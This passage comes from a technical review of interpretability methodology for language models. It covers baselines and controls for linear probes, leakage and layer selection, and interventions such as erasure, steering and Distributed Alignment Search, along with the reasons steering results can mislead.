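Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the state encodes the target, but a probe that reads a correlated variable instead will also have high selectivity. It will do much better on the real labels than on the random tags, which correlate with nothing.

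A control that tags each word at random makes little sense when the target belongs to a step of reasoning, so the control has to imitate a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) copies single hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answers directly. A probe predicted which states would make the direct answer correct, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

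A probe could score well by using only a state's position in the chain of reasoning, since late states may already contain the answer. A suitable control would be to shuffle the real labels among states at the same position in different chains. Each position would keep its share of successes, so a probe that used only position would score equally well on the shuffled labels.

### Untrained models and random directions

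The hidden states of an untrained transformer still depend on its input words, so a probe may recover any target that can be predicted from those words.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this baseline to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting hidden states. A language model described each latent, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The trained and random versions of the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar scores, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

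Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so consistent embeddings may be enough to produce latents that are easy to describe. The latents from trained and random models still differed in a way that good descriptions alone do not reveal. In the trained models, later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few.

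*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE instead. In one version, each of the SAE's decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version came close to a fully trained SAE on three measures:

| Measure | Near-random directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
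| Probing with the best single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These directions are only partly random, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that direction. A stricter version for decoding fixes the encoder, and therefore the readout directions, at random values. At one setting, the best single latent from this version was 65 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent for the trained SAE and 50 per cent for guessing, so random readouts gave three quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. The SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, enough that some will match almost any concept by chance.

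### What the prompt gives away

Questions that test knowledge use different words from questions that test reasoning, so a probe can separate them without detecting any difference in how the model processes them. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, examined this in five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They took 100 exam questions from each of 16 subjects and labelled eight subjects as knowledge, such as anatomy, and eight as reasoning, such as formal logic. Probes on the hidden states separated the two groups with a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms.

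The researchers then trained the same classifier on short character sequences from the prompts. To make the comparison fair, they reduced the text and the hidden states to 64 numbers each and used the same splits and penalty. The text alone scored 0.755, and the hidden states scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher. To test whether chance could explain this lead, they repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 subjects into two labelled groups of eight. In 5 per cent of these divisions, the lead exceeded roughly 0.11 to 0.13, depending on the model, so none of the observed leads was significant.

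If a probe on the hidden state predicts the target only as well as a classifier given just the prompt text, the probe's score is no evidence that the state represents anything beyond the wording. The state may well still represent the target, since the model computes the state from the prompt and can represent something that the prompt also gives away.

Kazei used text baselines to check probes for correct answers and for refusals in small language models. Test sets for correctness often mix well-known facts with events from after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions about well-known facts but only 20 per cent of those about later events. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detected only the date would predict correctness with 71 per cent accuracy. Kazei therefore added questions about obscure older facts, and the model answered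 a third of these correctly.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four text baselines, the most generous of which also used the domain and difficulty category. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe led by about 3 points or less in predicting correctness, but by 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. All the model's refusals concerned later events, but the probe still led by 9.6 points when Kazei compared the refusals only with wrong answers about later events.

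The weak result for correctness did not hold for every model. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Leakage and the choice of layer

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad showed how much leakage can matter by using a meaningless label. They divided their 16 subjects alphabetically into two halves and trained probes on OLMo 3 7B to predict which half a question's subject was in. When the training and test data both contained questions from every subject, the probe scored 0.802. When they kept whole subjects out of training, it scored 0.574, which was not significant. The first probe could learn features specific to each subject and associate them with that subject's half.

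Shuffling the labels of individual questions does not reveal this problem. When the researchers did this, the score of 0.802 appeared highly significant (p = 0.0001). This is because the real label is the same for all questions in a subject, while the shuffled labels differ within a subject and are much harder to learn. Shuffling has to keep each subject's questions together, as the split does.

The right group to hold out depends on how the examples resemble one another. If the researcher made them from a few sentence templates, the test examples should come from templates that don't appear in training. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all states from one question in the same fold, because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Matched pairs also need to stay together, as they did in Henry's comparison of estimators.

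Trying many layers and reporting the best one also inflates the score. Suppose a probe has no real signal and its accuracy at each layer varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the layers were independent, the best of 29 would be about 4 points above chance on average. Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller. Kazei's probe scores were the best of 29 layers and the text baseline scores were the best of only four, which slightly favours the probe. A test with shuffled labels indicated that leads of around 1 point should not count as evidence.

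One remedy is to choose the layer using validation data. Another is to repeat the choice for every shuffled labelling, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did. Their results are also evidence against treating the best layer as the place where a concept resides. No model had its largest difference between the two classes at the same location for all three question sets. In Qwen 3.5 27B, it was at layer 11 for one set, layer 1 for another and layer 5 for the third.

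### Variables that depend on one another

In arithmetic, researchers can list the related variables in advance. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the final digits is 3 × 7 = 21, which fixes both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the carry could therefore succeed by reading the product.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) probed 108 such concepts at five layers of three models, giving 1,620 combinations. They called a concept decodable if the average states for its values differed along at least one direction by more than shuffled labels would explain. In the unmodified states, 89 per cent of the combinations met this criterion. However, depending on the model and task, 78 to 91 per cent of concept pairs had subspaces that were closer together than chance would predict, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits.

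Kumar and colleagues looked for a separate representation of each concept by fitting curves to the hidden states, such as a helix whose radius changes with the value. They then removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the curves again. They called a curve "owned" by the concept if the evidence for it rose relative to a simple baseline, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 verdicts, 19 per cent were "owned" and the rest "inherited".

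Under this strict rule, a curve that survives with weaker evidence still counts as inherited. For some concepts, the result also follows from the arithmetic. The average state for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the states for the products 1, 21 and 81. Removing every direction that separates the products must therefore remove the differences between final digits, whether or not the model represents those digits separately. As expected, the last digit in multiplication was inherited in all 30 verdicts.

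A researcher could train a probe for the last digit on a set that leaves out problems whose final digits multiply to 81, then test it on those problems. If the probe reads a separate code for the digit 1, it should still predict 1 after training on products of 1 and 21, but if it has merely learned which products end in 1, it should fail. Holding the product of the final digits fixed would not help, because the last digit would then be fixed too.

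### A different style or dataset

A probe may depend on a property that all its training examples share, which an ordinary test set from the same source would not reveal. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates three such changes. The researchers trained probes in four models to detect correct answers to medical exam questions in textbook style. They then changed the writing style, the specialty or the dataset:

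| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing styles | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam dataset | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, another exam dataset | 0.21 |

The probes were logistic regressions. Difference of means did better on clinical notes, and its AUROC fell less on average across styles (0.075, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression). Training logistic regression on all four styles raised its AUROC on the three other styles by 0.06 on average, so part of the fall came from a lack of varied training data.

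AUROC fell sharply on MedMCQA, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting its questions in the training set's format made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). The researchers suspect the fall comes from how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they reached that explanation by elimination and did not test it.

They also compared the probes with the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. In the two larger models, this probability did about as well as the probe. For such a target, a text-only classifier cannot replace the model's output as a baseline.

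### When a low score misleads

Small test sets can hide a real signal. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a true value of 0.6 is hard to distinguish from 0.5. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Kazei's probe for correctness on obscure questions had only 153 examples in five folds, so a single question changed a fold's accuracy by about 3 points, as much as the effect being measured.

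A probe's score also depends on which layer and token it reads. In Kazei's study, refusals and other answers overlapped heavily in the two dominant components at layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B, but refusals formed a separate cluster by layer 28. A probe at the last token of the question may miss information that appears only once the model writes its answer.

A linear probe can miss a nonlinear code even with suitable data and a suitable layer, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one dimension. It can also miss a signal that differs from question to question. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe was near chance for Qwen on questions about causes, with an AUROC of 0.52. But directions they built separately for each question, from the same labelled states, raised the model's accuracy on that task from 56 to 86 per cent.

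Strict controls can remove real signals along with false ones. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured this by adding an artificial difference between two groups of subjects to OLMo's hidden states, along one random direction at a time, for ten directions. After they removed the variation that the prompt's words could predict, the probe detected no differences of up to 2 standard deviations in any direction, and detected differences of 4 standard deviations in only five of the ten. Their failure to find a general signal for reasoning therefore does not rule out a moderate one.

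### What to report

A reader can judge a probe's score only if the report includes at least the following:

- **Data and splits:** the number of examples and of separate topics, templates or questions, and which of these the researcher kept out of training.
- **Search:** every layer, token position and type of probe tried, and whether the final choice used the test data.
- **Baselines:** shuffled labels with the choice of layer repeated, and a text-only classifier with the same splits. Add a control task for a flexible probe, an untrained model for a claim about what training produced, and random subspaces if the probe uses only some components.
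- **Intervals:** a 95 per cent interval for the score and for its lead over the best baseline, calculated by resampling whole topics or questions.
- **Related variables:** a list made before the experiment, with the result of holding each one fixed where possible.
- **Other text:** the score on at least one new style or dataset without refitting the probe.
- **Sensitivity, for a negative result:** the smallest artificial signal that the same procedure can detect.

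## Testing whether the model uses the decoded direction

A probe for birth year can pass all of these controls even if the year in the hidden state has no effect on the model's answers. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The state contains some information about the year | Some decoder beats a baseline that does not use the state |
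| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear probe, recovers the year accurately | R² above a stated threshold |
| 3. Identification | The estimated direction is the feature's own, apart from its sign and length | Recovery of the direction itself from a sample of states |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction from the features can stand in for the state | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
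| 5. Causal use | The model uses the year to produce its answer | Changing the year in the state changes the answer through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains the computation | Correct predictions for interventions that played no part in building the account |

Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the others. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while producing it through a different computation, which satisfies level 4 but not level 6.

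A probe supports only the first two claims. Shi and colleagues cite Hänni and colleagues (2024), who show that in a one-layer network with suitable random weights, a linear readout can tell whether any two yes-or-no inputs are both "yes". A probe for "French and polite" could therefore succeed in a network that never learned to combine the two. A neuron can also detect a feature well but have little effect on the model's predictions. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, removing one neuron that detects French text raised prediction loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

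### Erasing, adding and interchanging

Testing whether the model uses the decoded direction requires an intervention, which changes the hidden state while the model is running so that the later layers continue from the changed state. The earlier example with a label and a topic shows what each intervention does. The label adds w = (1, 0) to the state when it is 1 and nothing when it is 0, the topic adds t times (0.6, 0.8), and the readout direction v = (1, −0.75) recovers the label without interference from the topic. With t = 2, the state is (2.2, 1.6) when the label is 1 and (1.2, 1.6) when it is 0.

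Erasure removes the target and checks whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as "amnesic probing". For a direction u of length 1, the erased state is

$$h' = h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

The choice of direction matters:

| Change to (2.2, 1.6) | Result | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the feature direction | (0, 1.6) | It disappears, along with part of the topic |
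| Erase the readout direction | (1.56, 2.08) | It still shifts the state, but now along the topic's direction |
| Subtract (v·h)w | (1.2, 1.6) | It disappears, and the topic is intact |

The last row uses v to measure the label and w to remove it, and gives exactly the state for label 0.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the state and checking whether the output moves as expected. Adding w to (1.2, 1.6) gives (2.2, 1.6), the state for label 1. Adding v gives (2.2, 0.85), the state for a label of 1.56 and a topic of 1.06, so it overshoots the label and nearly halves the topic.

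An interchange takes the size of the change from real data. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, then gives the base state the source's coordinate along a direction u of length 1:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}}+(u\cdot h_{\text{source}}-u\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,u$$

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8). The base state is (2, 1) for someone born in the 1920s, and the source state is (7, 1) for someone born in the 1980s. Their coordinates along u are 2 and 5, so the interchange adds (5 − 2)u = (1.8, 2.4) to the base. The result is (3.8, 3.4), whose coordinate along u is 5. The coordinate at right angles to u stays at −1. If the model uses u for the birth year, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

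Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, learns the direction from the results of such interchanges:

1. Start with a random direction.
2. Interchange the coordinate between a base and a source, and let the model finish.
3. Measure how far the output is from the one that the source's value calls for.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce this error, keeping the model's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

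DAS finds several directions at once by learning a rotation of the whole space and interchanging a few of the rotated coordinates. It requires the correct output for each interchange, but it doesn't fit a probe.

### Accurate probes with no effect

Emneby and colleagues used DAS as a reference for judging least-squares and ridge probes on two testbeds.

The first is a transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions that predicts the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible prediction depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues calculated the belief state exactly for every sequence of up to eight symbols and fitted probes to it. They then made the smallest change to the transformer's state that would shift the probe's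 reading to a chosen belief. The intervention error is the squared difference between the resulting predictions and those the chosen belief implies, averaged over 496 target beliefs and three starting points.

The second testbed is birth years in Llama-2-7B. The prompt gives a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. The researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected decade. For example, probabilities of 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 8 give an expected decade of 3.8. They interchanged coordinates between people at layer 8. The intervention error is the squared difference between the new expected decade and the source's true decade.

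| Testbed | Direction from | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

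In Llama, the least-squares direction decodes the birth year with the lowest error, but interchanging along it leaves the intervention error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction influences the answer most but decodes the birth year worst.

The variances and angles explain the difference. An interchange moves the state only as far as two people differ along the chosen direction, and only part of that movement is along the direction the model uses. If DAS has found that direction, a least-squares interchange moves the state along it by about 0.5 per cent of the typical difference between two people along it (√0.021 × cos 84.7° / √8.28). A ridge interchange moves the state by about 61 per cent of that difference.

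The decoding errors for Llama make least squares look more accurate than it is, because the researchers fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 people and measured the error on the same people. In the held-out check described earlier, least squares predicted birth years less accurately than ridge.

The data for the small transformer included every possible sequence, so overfitting can't explain the result. The least-squares probe decoded the belief state about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but intervening on its direction still had no effect. A single direction, along which the hidden states had a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 92 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe's decoding error was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. A probe can therefore decode new data accurately even when the model doesn't use its direction.

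The comparison also favours ridge because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error, then used the same measure to judge ridge. They had only about a dozen penalties to choose from and fitted each probe for decoding alone, so the choice can't explain why one probe's direction came within 30 degrees of the DAS direction. But the results don't show that a penalty chosen for decoding would work as well. As the penalty grew, decoding became steadily worse, while the intervention error fell and then rose again.

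Control over Llama's answers was also partial. If every interchange moved the answer the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, the fall in error from 13.7 to 7.1 would put that fraction at 28 per cent. Another possible explanation is that the intervention erased the year and left the model answering with the average decade, which would also roughly halve the error. This is less likely because Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that moving states along a birth-year direction shifts the model's answers. Using several different sources with the same base person would test it directly.

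The components with large least-squares weights might have no effect individually but matter in combination. To test this, the researchers ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest weights in Llama and found no direction with an effect. These components held only 35 per cent of the squared weight, so the search did not cover the whole probe.

### Converting a readout direction into a steering direction

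Even a perfectly estimated readout direction can be the wrong one to add to the hidden state. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this for brain recordings, where a channel with no signal can have a large weight because it helps to cancel noise.

In their example, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear readout has weights (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which contains no signal. Its correlation with the class label is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

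To recover the direction in which the signal appears, multiply the readout direction by the covariance matrix of all the states, $\Sigma_h$, and divide by the variance of the readout:

$$w=\frac{\Sigma_h v}{v^\top\Sigma_h v}$$

Here $\Sigma_h$ includes the difference between the classes, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first channel:

$$\Sigma_h v=\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

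The variance of the readout is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so w = (1, 0) and the second channel drops out, as it should.

Each entry of w is the covariance of one coordinate with the readout, divided by the readout's variance. For a least-squares probe, this makes w proportional to the coordinates' covariances with the target itself. If the target is yes-or-no, w then points along the difference of means. A researcher can therefore calculate this direction without fitting a probe. In Llama, the very large penalties that turn the ridge probe towards this direction gave worse interventions than the best penalty, so the converted direction isn't always the best to use.

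Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the shrinkage family described earlier to test the range of directions between LDA (α = 0) and the difference of means (α = 1). Their targets were the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

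Probing worked best at α between about 0.5 and 0.75, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best at α between 0.91 and 0.997. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was in all six combinations of model and target, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers varied the layer.

For truthfulness, the probe direction at α = 0.5 had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. Much of this gap follows from the angle between the two directions. The probe directions had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed their steering strength to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the difference of means.

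For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better. However, probing used whole review passages, while steering used short openings followed by "Overall, the experience was". When both used the same text, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

The same distinction applies to instruction conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make the model follow the developer instead of the user in four kinds of conflict. The unmodified model did so in 13.2 per cent of usable replies. Steering along the LDA direction, which separated the outcomes best at layer 12, raised this only to 15.6 per cent. Steering along the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0 per cent. At a lower steering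 strength, the average gave 39.5 per cent, while the four directions used separately gave 11 to 26 per cent. Averaging may have kept what the conflicts share and cancelled some of what is specific to each. Steering still had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order.

### How a successful intervention can mislead

Adding too much along the direction can make the model's replies incoherent. In one setting tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, an automatic check classified 27.6 per cent of replies as following the developer, but 98.3 per cent of all replies were repetitive loops. They therefore counted only coherent replies in their results. They also tried setting the coordinate along the direction to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. This worked about as well (52.2 per cent) and kept the text more coherent at extreme strengths.

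Interchanges avoid extreme coordinates, but they can still produce a state that never occurs naturally. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that such states can activate pathways the model does not normally use. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the target but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0 but would change the output if it moved. An interchange along (0.71, 0.71) from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which matches the source along the chosen direction. The output changes only because the second coordinate has taken a value it never has naturally. DAS could learn this direction, since it is rewarded for changing the output. One check is to interchange each part of the direction separately. Here, neither interchange would change the output, because the first coordinate does not affect it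 and the second is 0 in both the source and the base.

Backup pathways can make a direction seem unused when the model does use it. If two token positions hold the target and a later layer uses the larger of the two values, erasing one copy leaves the output unchanged. The model may also have passed the information on before the layer where the researcher intervenes. Modell's steering of release dates, for example, had no effect by layer 20. An intervention that has no effect at one layer and position therefore shows only that the model did not need that copy. Repeating the intervention at earlier layers and at several positions together can show whether the model relies on another copy.

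Correlated features make it hard to tell what an intervention changed, since a difference of means contains everything that differs between the two classes. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" by comparing factual questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering along this direction made the three models decline to answer more of the questions on which they had previously given inconsistent wrong answers. The increases were 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect.

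The random direction rules out general disruption as the main cause. However, 68 to 92 per cent of the "unknown" class were questions the models had already declined to answer, so the direction may represent declining to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. Building the direction only from wrong answers would help separate the two, but Sadeghi and Becker did not try this.

### Why steering is unreliable

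Steering can have the intended effect on average but still move many examples the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, Braun used 250 questions, computed the difference between the hidden states for an answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't, and steered with the average difference.

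Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose three differences are (1, 0) and the fourth is (−1, 0). Their average, the steering direction, is (0.5, 0), which pushes the fourth example the wrong way. The average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering direction predicted the size of the effect and the share of examples that moved the wrong way.

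Steering also tended to work better when the two classes were further apart along the steering direction. Braun measured this separation as the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the classes often overlapped heavily along the difference of means, while LDA separated them completely. LDA's result is weak evidence that the behaviour is linearly readable, because Braun fitted LDA to 1,000 states in 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same states. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear readout can almost always separate the classes perfectly, however the examples are labelled.

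Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. The resulting steering directions differed, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is a poor approximation for some behaviours. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one model and one steering method.

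*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to use a probe for correct answers to make the model answer correctly more often. The attempts included using the probe's weights, the difference of means and three small trained networks. None consistently improved performance on new questions. One of the networks, trained by reinforcement learning, achieved a higher reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

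With so few tasks, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The model might also use its estimate of correctness for something other than choosing the answer, such as expressing confidence. A failed intervention is more informative if the same procedure works on a target that the model is known to use. Emneby and colleagues chose birth years for this reason. A working direction was already known, so when the least-squares direction had no effect, the failure was due to the probe.
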